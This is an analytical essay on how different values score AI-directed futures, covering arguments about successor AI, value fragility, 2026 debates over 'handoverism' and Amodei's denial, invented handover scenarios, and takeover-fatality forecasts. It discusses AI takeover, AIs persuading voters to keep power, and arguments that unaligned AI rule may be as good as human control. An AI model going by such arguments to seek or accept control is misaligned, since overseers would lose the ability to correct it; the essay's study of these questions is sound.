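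If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another from a civilisation that had simulated it, and none would have taken a 10 percent risk of extinction. But a mean civilisation could keep its own planet and still receive another. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated people before releasing them. They pass if they would hand their own planet to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, and if they would first check that its people could pass the same test. If only one civilisation in ten passes, the procedure takes about ten times as many resources.

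This reasoning works most easily for someone who chooses the policy she would want everyone in her position to follow. Christiano thinks it should also persuade someone who cares only about what her own actions cause, because she can't be sure she lives in the real world. She might be one of the simulated people, with somebody outside checking whether she is kind enough to be let out.

Christiano cheerfully calls the argument "completely insane". One commenter objected that a simulated civilisation has to use less computing power than its simulators, so the simulators can't watch it run equally large simulations of its own. They would have to predict what it would do, and predicting alien societies that well might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn a great deal by trying many variations.

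Even if the scheme works, it supports a high s only for minds that arose in roughly the way ours did. AI companies train systems on human writing and then on tasks, rather than rerunning evolution. Christiano would still much rather build aligned AI, because it leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible. He regards a good successor as a fallback if alignment proves too hard.

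### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an s close to zero in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He thinks a future whose goals don't reliably inherit the details of human morality will contain "almost nothing of worth", because human values have many parts and leaving out just one can ruin everything. He doesn't object to strangeness, and expects a good future to be full of beings whose lives he couldn't understand.

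Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and love but not care whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might value discoveries but not experience, and fill the universe with science that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

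The argument depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten things that matter. An AI that gets nine right and leaves one out has an s of 0.9 if the future's value is the average of the scores, and 0 if it is their product. An AI that gets halfway on all ten has an s of 0.5 with the average and about 0.001 with the product. Yudkowsky says that more than one part is indispensable, but not that every part is.

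Whether a part of human values is indispensable depends on who is judging the future. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure and pain matter, would welcome a universe that replayed its best experience forever. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's horror at that universe also values other things, so a future can fall short in more ways by their standards.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily come to dislike repetition. Exploring is useful, but only until the mind finds a good option, which it can then stick with. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk that evolution happened to give us.

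His colleague Nate Soares addressed the charge of human chauvinism in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares would count it as a win if the future were full of weird minds having their own kinds of fun. He thinks people hear him asking for AIs that share his taste for vanilla ice cream, when he wants them to share his wish that everyone, aliens included, should have ice cream they enjoy. That generous wish is still a human value, and an AI won't have it unless something puts it there. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, he predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would leave the reachable universe a wasteland. He expects even a random alien species to do much better.

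Soares says he is stating his position more than arguing for it. Christiano, commenting on the 2023 essay, thought it overlooked the view of people like Hanson and Sutton. On that view, as he summarised it, examples such as endless paperclips make respect for AIs look foolish only because they rely on the unrealistic assumption that AIs will want sterile, dull things. Another commenter suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among others whom they benefited from helping, and that training AIs together in settings that reward cooperation might have a similar effect. AIs may not develop cosmopolitan values by default, but nobody has shown how hard it would be to instil them.

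### Barnett's case for near equality

Matthew Barnett, one of the three writers who thought the only real choice was whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves, has argued that s could be close to 1 for a total utilitarian. He made the case in two posts, in 2023 and 2024, which together run roughly as follows:

1. A total utilitarian wants as much happiness or satisfied preference as possible, and doesn't mind whose it is.
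2. Aligned AI will do what people want.
3. People mostly want things for themselves, their families and their friends.
4. So a future with aligned AI will add to total welfare mainly as a side effect of people's consumption.
5. Unaligned AIs will probably be conscious too, and will satisfy their own preferences.
6. Therefore alignment may make little difference to total welfare.

For the third step, Barnett notes that only 3.1 percent of American household spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but he doesn't think it's obvious that they give away a larger share. Most also still eat meat, though many privately admit that they dislike the suffering it causes.

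Barnett adds that human preferences often conflict with total utilitarianism. People seem to prefer small, rich populations to larger, poorer ones that might contain more welfare. They also like to keep nature wild, even where a data centre could house enormous numbers of happy digital minds. AIs might not share these preferences, in which case s could be above 1. Barnett doesn't claim to know that it is. He concludes that the value of alignment is very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and plausibly about neutral.

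In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), Barnett also called the usual preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He respects the autonomy of many humans whose values he strongly dislikes, and would try to do the same for an AI.

### Whether the AIs would be conscious

If only conscious beings matter, s can't be higher than the chance that the AIs, or whatever they create, are conscious, unless their future would be better than ours. Someone who thinks that chance is 60 percent and values a conscious AI civilisation half as much as a good human one would set s at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

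Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not by anything special to living tissue.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is less sure, because AIs learn differently from animals. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain seem to help it do so. An AI is usually trained by a separate process that adjusts it after it has acted, and the AI never receives the reward as an input. Shah gave about a 20 percent chance that something like this explains why animals need feelings and AIs don't, though he called the number very made-up.

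But consciousness alone doesn't make a future good. Soares has a category for futures that contain a great deal of conscious experience but are less good than lives like a fairly happy person's today. The worst of these futures are no better than an empty universe. Conscious AIs might also suffer. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor speculated in 2017 that a superintelligence might create vast numbers of workers capable of pain, if pain was the most efficient way to make them work. Humans have some sympathy that restrains them from doing this, but an AI that ruled alone might have none. A scorer who gives extra weight to suffering could reasonably put s below zero.

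Christiano thinks the preferences of the AIs in charge matter far more than their experiences, since their preferences determine what happens to the galaxies. For example, a few conscious AIs could fill the universe with unconscious machinery.

### Whether their goals include anyone's welfare

Barnett thinks it doesn't much matter what the AIs want, so long as getting it satisfies somebody. He sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip. He thinks a civilisation of paperclip makers who enjoyed their work would have real value.

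Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that this overlooks how much better a future could be if someone were trying to make it good. Computers that happened to feel mild satisfaction while making paperclips would produce far less welfare than the same computers running the best lives anyone could design. If he is right, nearly all the value will come from agents who create good lives on purpose, so s depends on how many of the AIs do so.

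Shah offered a simple model of why an unaligned AI would be expected to give Shah's values less weight than an aligned AI would. Suppose one could build a million value systems from human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity would give each of the thousand a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its values from the full million, so the expected weight on Shah's is only one in a million.

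Barnett objected that each human generation also draws new values, and few people call that a catastrophe. Shah answered that he has much more in common with future humans than with AIs, though he would worry about a generation that glorified war and slavery. The model also assumes that caring about everyone's welfare is a rare accident. Barnett thinks it is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious minds could reach, especially if they had learned from human writing. Shah thinks that some humans became utilitarians because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and he has no particular reason to expect empathy in an unaligned AI.

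Greenblatt gives another reason for pessimism. An AI that has seized power is atypical, because its makers presumably tried to give it values that would have stopped it. Their failure is evidence that they failed with its other values too. He guessed that such AIs would achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control, compared with 50 to 90 percent for aliens. Barnett found this ranking bizarre, since AIs learn from human data and aliens don't. But training on human data teaches an AI about human values without ensuring that it adopts them. Greenblatt's figures also apply only to AIs that have already taken over.

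### How the owners would use their resources

Barnett and Greenblatt also disagree about what people would do with several billion galaxies. Greenblatt guesses that more than half of the resources in space would go to whatever people favoured after careful, fairly altruistic reflection. People who never reflect probably won't want galaxies. The very rich already spend a reasonable share of their money on altruism and much of the rest on status, which takes little matter or energy.

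Even a small share of altruistic spending could account for most of the value created. Suppose people spend 97 percent of their resources on themselves and 3 percent on creating the best possible lives, and that a unit of resources yields 1 unit of welfare when spent selfishly and 1,000 when spent on those lives. With 100 units of resources, they produce 97 + 3,000 = 3,097 units of welfare. If AIs enjoy their own consumption just as much but spend only 0.3 percent on creating good lives, they produce 99.7 + 300 = 399.7 units, so s is 399.7 / 3,097, or about 0.13. If spending on those lives yielded only twice as much welfare as selfish spending, the totals would be 103 and 100.3, and s would be about 0.97.

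Barnett rejects the claim that selfish uses of resources create far less value than altruistic ones. He argues that an AI that selfishly gives itself an extremely intense pleasure adds as much happiness as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else. Greenblatt answers that selfish owners have no reason to multiply, and that about ten billion people enjoying themselves would use the universe very inefficiently. He also suspects that AIs trained by current methods will want certain outcomes rather than pleasant experiences for themselves. Barnett thinks that AIs may be more eager than humans to reproduce. The 3.1 percent that Americans give away can't settle this, because the donors still have living expenses such as rent.

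### How good human-directed futures would be

The definition of s compares AI rule with a *good* human-directed future, but humans might not create one. Barnett's argument is mostly about this possibility. He thinks the likely human future would fall so far short of a utilitarian's ideal that an AI future might easily be as good.

A scorer can keep the two questions apart by estimating the likely human future on the same scale. Suppose she values an AI future at 0.2 and expects a future under human control to reach only 0.25. Then s is 0.2, but losing control would reduce the value she expects by only a fifth. Yudkowsky and Barnett might find each other's numbers absurd partly because one compares AI rule with the best that people could do and the other compares it with what people will probably do.

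Greenblatt guessed that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value he would get if he were in control himself, and that AI control would achieve about one ninth. AI control would therefore be worth about a sixth as much as human control, which fits his range of 10 to 30 percent. He said he was incredibly unconfident in these numbers.

If value is fragile, most scorers should also expect less value from a future that other humans direct, since Carlsmith's point about small differences in values applies to people too. Anyone who counts fragility against AIs but not against other people needs a reason to think that human values are similar enough, or would become so if people reflected. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge to a large extent, but nobody has yet carried out the reflection that would test this prediction.

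The human future could also go badly for reasons unrelated to consumption. Bradley and Saad argued in 2025 that aligning conscious AIs could easily wrong them. If so, a prosperous human society might depend on mistreating billions of digital workers. Barnett raises the possibility that AIs capable of suffering will be more productive and concludes that alignment could then do more harm than good.

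Tom Davidson's 2025 essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* considers a single person who seizes power with the help of AI. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for immoral behaviour, and life sometimes still rewards it. Developers can leave such rewards out of an AI's training, and can monitor its actions and even its thoughts much more closely than a person's. Davidson agrees with Greenblatt that a takeover would be evidence that the AI has bad values, but he thinks the same applies to a human, since kind people seldom seize power. He still thinks an AI is more likely than a human to have values so alien that it would create nothing worthwhile, because a human dictator would probably enjoy at least something that other people can recognise as good.

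The value of s depends on the outcome chosen for the bottom of the scale as well as the one chosen for the top. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI would be much better than a universe that nobody ever uses, but probably somewhat worse than the extinction of all civilisation from Earth, because aliens might then settle our part of space and do better with it. His s is therefore positive if the bottom is a universe that stays empty, but probably slightly negative if it is one that aliens inherit.

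### Living people and the human species

Barnett's near equality holds only for total utilitarians. He considers two other kinds of scorer, and for both of them alignment is clearly valuable.

Some people care about the survival of the human species in itself. If humans die out, their value for s is close to zero, however happy the AIs are. They also have a strong reason to delay AI. Barnett points out that they could accept putting off a cure for ageing by a century, even if billions of people died as a result, if the delay made human extinction one percentage point less likely. He rejects their view as speciesist.

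Other people care mainly about those alive now. For them a distant AI civilisation hardly counts, and s depends on what the AIs do to present people. It is about zero if the AIs kill everyone, and could be high if they keep everyone alive and make them rich. Barnett is quite sympathetic to this view. It leads him to support alignment but oppose long delays, because people who are old or ill today can't wait for a safer version. He thinks delay is probably a mistake if the risk of extinction is below about one in three.

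That threshold comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, and it depends on how satisfaction rises with consumption. The model gives that threshold when satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If the satisfaction from extra wealth diminishes somewhat faster than that, the model implies much more caution, because even unlimited wealth can't make up for a serious chance of death. The exception is when AI also makes people live much longer, since that can make up for a risk of dying sooner.

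Greenblatt finds it implausible to care only about existing people, because someone who did would be indifferent to the torture of any number of future people. He also thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. On his own long-term view, people should keep delaying AI until another year of delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares about living people but values each additional gain in wealth or lifespan less than the last, he thinks the delay should end when another year would reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point.

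In an exchange with Greenblatt, Barnett put rough numbers on his own values, which aren't purely utilitarian. He valued AI built tomorrow at 100 if aligned and 15 if unaligned, which makes his s 0.15, inside Greenblatt's range. If AI arrived a century later, the figures would be 50 and 25, raising his s to 0.5. He explained that much of what he cares about, including the people now alive, their communities and their present values, will be gone in a hundred years whichever kind of AI gets built.

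## Futures in which people survive but AI is in control

In one hypothetical future, nine billion people are healthy, rich and safe, and AIs make every large decision about where society goes next. Lena calls this a catastrophe because humanity has permanently lost control of its future. Omar agrees with her on every fact, but he calls it a success because he cares about minds and how well they live. Some of the people working on AI have the permanent disempowerment that Lena mourns as their goal.

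These futures are harder to score than human extinction, which is a single condition, because they include both labour camps and paradises. The ratio s from the previous section doesn't help much. A total utilitarian could put it near 1 if the AIs fill the galaxies with good lives, and Lena could accept that figure without changing her mind, because her complaint is about who decides. Welfare and self-government have no common unit, so each person scoring these futures has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

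Some people feel both regret and relief at the prospect of AI rule, and a survey that asks only whether they count it as doom would not record this. A man who builds AI at one of the big labs told Ruxandra Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". But he could see no other option once superintelligence exists, and he thought it much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die.

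### The quarrel over "handoverism"

In the autumn of 2026, people began to argue publicly about these futures under the name "handoverism". The word has no settled meaning, which explains much of the disagreement.

One of the main documents is *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt and his five coauthors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They expect that if companies keep racing, people will lose effective control of their AIs as the AIs become superintelligent. Successful alignment wouldn't reassure them much, because a tiny group, possibly one person, would then command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and some of the options the AIs offered would amount to taking over the world.

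In *AI 2040*, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid the race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as ten careful years in which people work out alignment, share out the power that AI brings and keep the ability to turn back. Teslo, however, considers it the most concrete account of handover there is. These descriptions can both be right, because people could share power carefully on the way to superintelligence and still have little of it afterwards.

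The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in October, in "Against Against Handover". According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

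He compares five forms of AI rule, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh draws them as stops on a slider that starts from human control today. Kemalist AI is named after Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey from above. Night Watchman takes its name from political philosophy, where a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI with only those duties would leave most of life alone, whereas the God form has no such limit. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would be willing to prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks he favours this form, though she isn't sure she has understood him correctly.

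Handing control to an AI looks most reasonable to someone who sees the state as a service provider. On that view, a government exists to supply safety, roads, courts and medicine, and people should switch to a better supplier as they would switch banks. But bank customers' main protection is that they can leave, and people would have no alternative to a godlike AI that ran everything. Citizens also use the state to work out together what they want, and handing that job to a supplier would mean giving up part of the state's purpose.

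In her November 11 essay, Teslo writes for people who want humanity to survive and says little to those who welcome extinction. Her main objection is that even if AI control goes well, people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence, on which Alexander's offer depends.

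Another of her worries would remain even if the AI were perfect. She finds no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines do all the work. Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives a small example in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. A friend of his asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to optimise a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. It is hard to say what the friend contributed to that record.

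According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the labs supports some form of handoverism, and thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. The figure is her own estimate, not a survey result, and it covers a range of views. Some of the people she describes welcome AI rule, while others, like the man from the lab, are only resigned to it. A few weeks later, Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cited the figure as the share of the AI safety community that supports handover, omitting the words "outside the labs".

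Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this view "the silent consensus". He told Axios that it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and added: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, denied and disavowed any such consensus. Mowshowitz also reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control of AIs by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks that on the present path this will fail and people will quickly lose control.

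### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Madison Mills (2026) wrote that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

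The reasoning she reports runs roughly like this:

1. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.
2. AI will one day be demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, preventing disasters or keeping people from harming themselves.
3. Refusing to hand over control will then be irrational, and perhaps unethical.

Comparing an AI that governs to a self-driving car is sensible only up to a point. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and everyone agrees that the car has driven well if it arrives without hitting anybody. Governing includes deciding what counts as a good result, for instance how much liberty to give up for how much safety, and accident statistics can't show whether an AI has decided that correctly.

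In a written reply the same day, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He directly rejected the service-provider view, arguing that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

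He also said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it do a task from start to finish, though Axios stood by its report. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he opposes handing over governance but has mixed views on automating tasks. He thinks letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs could save many lives, but other uses might need to be slowed or stopped to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay" with one.

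The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, several of which Mills had collected. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to humans. In February 2026 he said that people will really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. These remarks are about handing over tasks, some of them very grave, and he had added that people will often prefer to keep control themselves, even where an AI would decide better.

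Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" sketches a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. That passage is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. A company slide that came out in litigation also described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He found nothing else that conflicts with the denial, which he thinks matches what Amodei has consistently told the public.

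Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. Such statements are useful for guessing what Anthropic will do, but they are weaker evidence of what Amodei privately thinks. Someone who expects a handoff also may not want it.

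The two sides also define "handoverist" differently. For Williams, a handoverist is someone who believes humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Mills describes a view about giving AI "some decision-making power", and by that standard nearly everyone who uses AI is a handoverist. Mowshowitz, for example, asks what people think his session with Claude Code, a programming assistant, is doing. Amodei could sincerely reject the view Williams describes while accepting much of the one Mills describes.

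But his line between governing and doing tasks may be hard to maintain. Claude already wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to the Straits Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will have become too complicated. People could then keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them. Because they would have agreed to each step but not to the result, it isn't clear whether to call this a handover or a takeover. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to collect reports on how much of AI development companies have automated, which would show at least part of this change.

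### Whether anyone has another plan

Mowshowitz, writing on December 4, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted and not a good solution, but that they have nothing better. Every alternative he has seen for a world with superintelligence either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only other plan he knows of that isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. Since the companies are building it, he concludes that "The Plan is No Plan", and that when they talk of doing something democratic, they are really hoping that people and wiser AIs will work it out later.

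His test case is Barak's proposal, which he calls an excellent post of its type. But he says it essentially consists of gradually improving alignment and monitoring, on a better trajectory than today's. That would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of plans, and Mowshowitz himself says it would be really good for someone to come up with a better plan. *AI 2040* attempts this, though it delays superintelligence without ruling it out. A ban on superintelligence would also face the constant pressure that wears down the other plans, if a poster at OpenAI known as roon is right. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that for decades betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success,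 and that organisations end up hastening that future whatever their original purpose. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

### Likely, preferable, good, legitimate

Ball remarks that people don't always think handover is good. Much of the dispute mixes that question with three others: whether handover is likely, whether it is better than the alternatives, and who may decide on it. A person can think handover is likely but not better than the alternatives, or better than the alternatives but not good. Someone who thinks it is good can still object to who decides on it.

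The likelihood of these futures is a forecasting question. Barak wants people to stay in control and the man from the lab has given up on that, but both expect people to lose control if things go on as they are. Teslo says she doesn't know whether the handoverists' vision will come true, and her objections don't depend on whether it does.

Whether handing control to an AI is better than the alternatives depends on what they are. Suppose someone scores extinction at 0, life under a benevolent AI at 60 and human control of superintelligence at 100. She thinks an AI that looks benevolent has an 80 percent chance of being benevolent and will otherwise kill everyone. Handover is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. If a failed attempt to keep control means extinction, she should prefer handover when the chance of keeping control is below 48 percent. Lena might score benevolent AI rule at only 10. With the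 other numbers unchanged, handover is worth 8 to her, and she should try to keep control whenever the chance of success is above 8 percent.

Another option is not to build superintelligence. If the scorer values a world much like today's at 70, and a ban has a 75 percent chance of holding, with extinction if it fails, this option scores 52.5, which is higher than handover. The man from the lab told Teslo that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point". His preference for handover depends on that forecast as much as on his values, and someone with the same values who thought a ban could hold might campaign for one.

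Alexander thinks handover to a fully aligned AI would be good, which is a stronger claim than that it would be better than extinction. Someone could prefer handover to extinction without thinking it good. Altman and Wang deny that handover would be good, but their short statements don't show what either would choose if extinction were the only alternative.

On who may decide, Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and *AI 2040* warns that the real decision would fall to a handful of people in one company. Amodei's answer mentions both legitimacy and self-determination. The two usually go together, but if a large majority freely voted to let an AI rule for ever, the vote would be legitimate by ordinary standards and would still end self-determination for everyone born afterwards.

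### Features that can change a verdict

*Reversibility* matters most to people who worry about mistakes. If people can take power back, they can correct an AI that turns out to be less benevolent than it seemed. But a legal right to dismiss a superintelligence works only if the AI complies, and it could also persuade voters to keep it, perhaps without lying. If people really could end the arrangement, it would be close to human control with tasks delegated to a very capable AI, so some forecasters would not call it disempowerment.

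*Consent* can come from everyone, a majority, governments or a company's board. People can also consent under pressure. Someone with gangrene who agrees to an amputation has made a real choice, but if the surgeon had caused the infection, most of us would view that consent differently. A public that accepts AI rule because AI companies have made every other future too dangerous is in a similar position. For some scorers, consent would make no difference. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On that view, presumably, even a majority could not hand that dominion to AI.

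*Who chose the AI's values* matters to someone who counts only welfare because it is evidence of whether the values are good. A few founders who write the values in private are more likely to write in their own interests or to forget people unlike themselves. Lena thinks it matters in itself, even if the values are good. Alexander's condition is that "we" determine the AI's alignment to our own satisfaction, so whether a future meets it depends heavily on how many people "we" includes.

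Futures in which AI is in control differ in how much people can still decide. Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that people living with superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors". A Labrador in a good home is well cared for and fond of its owners, but it has no say in whether the family moves. People who ran their own towns, schools and courts under an AI guardian would decide much more for themselves, even if the guardian had the last word on war and on building new AIs.

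### Two invented handovers

Two hypothetical futures, the Charter and the Gift, are set in 2070. In both, nine billion people live long, healthy and prosperous lives, an AI runs the economy, defence and the law, and nobody died in the transition. The two AIs are equally wise and kind.

Under the Charter, the public debated AI control for ten years, and then two thirds of voters in every country approved it. An assembly of ordinary citizens wrote the AI's values. Every twenty years people vote on whether to continue, and the AI would step down if they voted no. Towns run their own affairs, and settling other planets requires a human vote.

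Under the Gift, the founders of one company wrote the AI's values themselves and switched it on one night. Everyone else found out the next morning. No vote can end the AI's rule. People choose their homes, friends and pastimes, and the AI decides anything that affects more than one household.

The scores below are invented too. They run from 0, an empty universe, to 100, the best future each scorer thinks realistic.

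| Scorer | Charter | Gift | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 90 | 90 | The same minds live equally well in both. |
| Ruth | 75 | 65 | Humanity goes on in both, but makes more of its own history under the Charter. |
| Lena | 60 | 10 | People chose the Charter and can leave it. |
| Someone who thinks humans may never give up dominion | 15 | 5 | The vote makes the Charter less bad, but voters had no right to give dominion away. |

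If any score below 50 means catastrophe, Omar and Ruth count neither future as one, Lena counts only the Gift, and the last scorer counts both. Suppose a forecaster reports "a 20 percent chance that AI permanently directs society and people survive." Omar needs no more detail, because he counts neither future as a catastrophe, but Lena also needs to know how much of that 20 percent is the Gift.

If Lena could change one feature of the Gift, she would probably do best to ask for the vote every twenty years, because people could use it to get the other changes. They could threaten to end the arrangement unless the AI let the public rewrite its values or gave the towns their powers back. A single act of consent at the start would not give them that leverage.

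Even Omar has a reason to prefer the Charter if he has to choose before he knows how the AI will turn out. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would make life under it worth 20 to him, and that he values a return to human rule at 60. If people could never remove the AI, his expected value would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76. If they would notice the flaw and vote the AI out, it would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. If voters also dismissed a good AI by mistake one time in ten, his expected value would fall to 81.6, still above 76. The advantage disappears if a flawed AI could win the votes anyway.

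The Gift is also hard to classify. It is a handover in that its human founders deliberately gave an AI lasting control, but almost none of the other nine billion people agreed to this, so for them it is a takeover.

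## Recalculating a risk estimate under different values

A reader who disagrees with a forecaster about which futures are bad doesn't have to make a new forecast. If the forecaster has given separate probabilities for separate events, the reader can keep them and add them up differently:

1. List events that can't happen together and that cover every possibility, including "none of these".
2. Give each event a probability, so that the total is 100 percent.
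3. Let each scorer mark the events that he or she considers catastrophes.
4. Add the probabilities of the marked events.

The forecaster does the first two steps and the scorer the last two. Sometimes a scorer would mark only part of an event, as Lena would with permanent AI rule over survivors. Someone then has to split the event and estimate how likely each part is, because Lena can't work out from her values how often such rule would resemble the Charter.

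### Takeover and extinction in one forecast

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's guesses about what would happen to people afterwards, which appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now living to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent.

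Lena counts every takeover as a catastrophe, so for her this forecast gives a risk of 35 percent. For someone who counts only extinction, it gives 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9 percent. For someone who wants to know only her own chance of dying in a takeover, and has no reason to think she is safer than anyone else, it gives 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5 percent.

These results depend on how Greenblatt defines takeover. He means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, acting flagrantly against their developer's intentions and under no other human group's control. He excludes cases where AIs gain power by trading with people and then largely keep their side of the deals, and cases where digital minds that began as humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

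His definition of death is broader than biological death. If an AI rewired people's brains without their informed consent so that they adored it, he would count them as dead. He doesn't count people as dead if they agreed to have their minds uploaded, or would be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. It isn't extinction if people knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

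The 9 percent therefore covers a takeover by about 2036 followed by extinction at any time until about 2336. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths within a few years but says full extinction could take considerably longer. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for a narrower outcome, AI killing everyone within a decade.

Ruth can't adopt the 9 percent either. If the only survivors were contented uploads, Greenblatt would say that humanity had survived, but she might not. If she wouldn't, her figure is 9 percent plus the probability of that future, which he doesn't give. If Omar judges a future only by the minds that inherit it, he needs to know whether the AIs would be conscious. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they would be, he counts only the other 40 percent of the extinction cases as catastrophes, or 3.5 percent.

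### Other estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of building industry on a scale that might boil the oceans. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and that this delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. So a very weak motive could be enough for them to spare people. The AIs might care slightly about people, or expect somebody else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for keeping people alive.

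He puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds 4 percent for AIs that actively want to kill people or remake them, and about 5 percent for killing that helps the AIs win or keep power. He rounds the total to 25 percent and calls the exercise "pretty low-effort notes".

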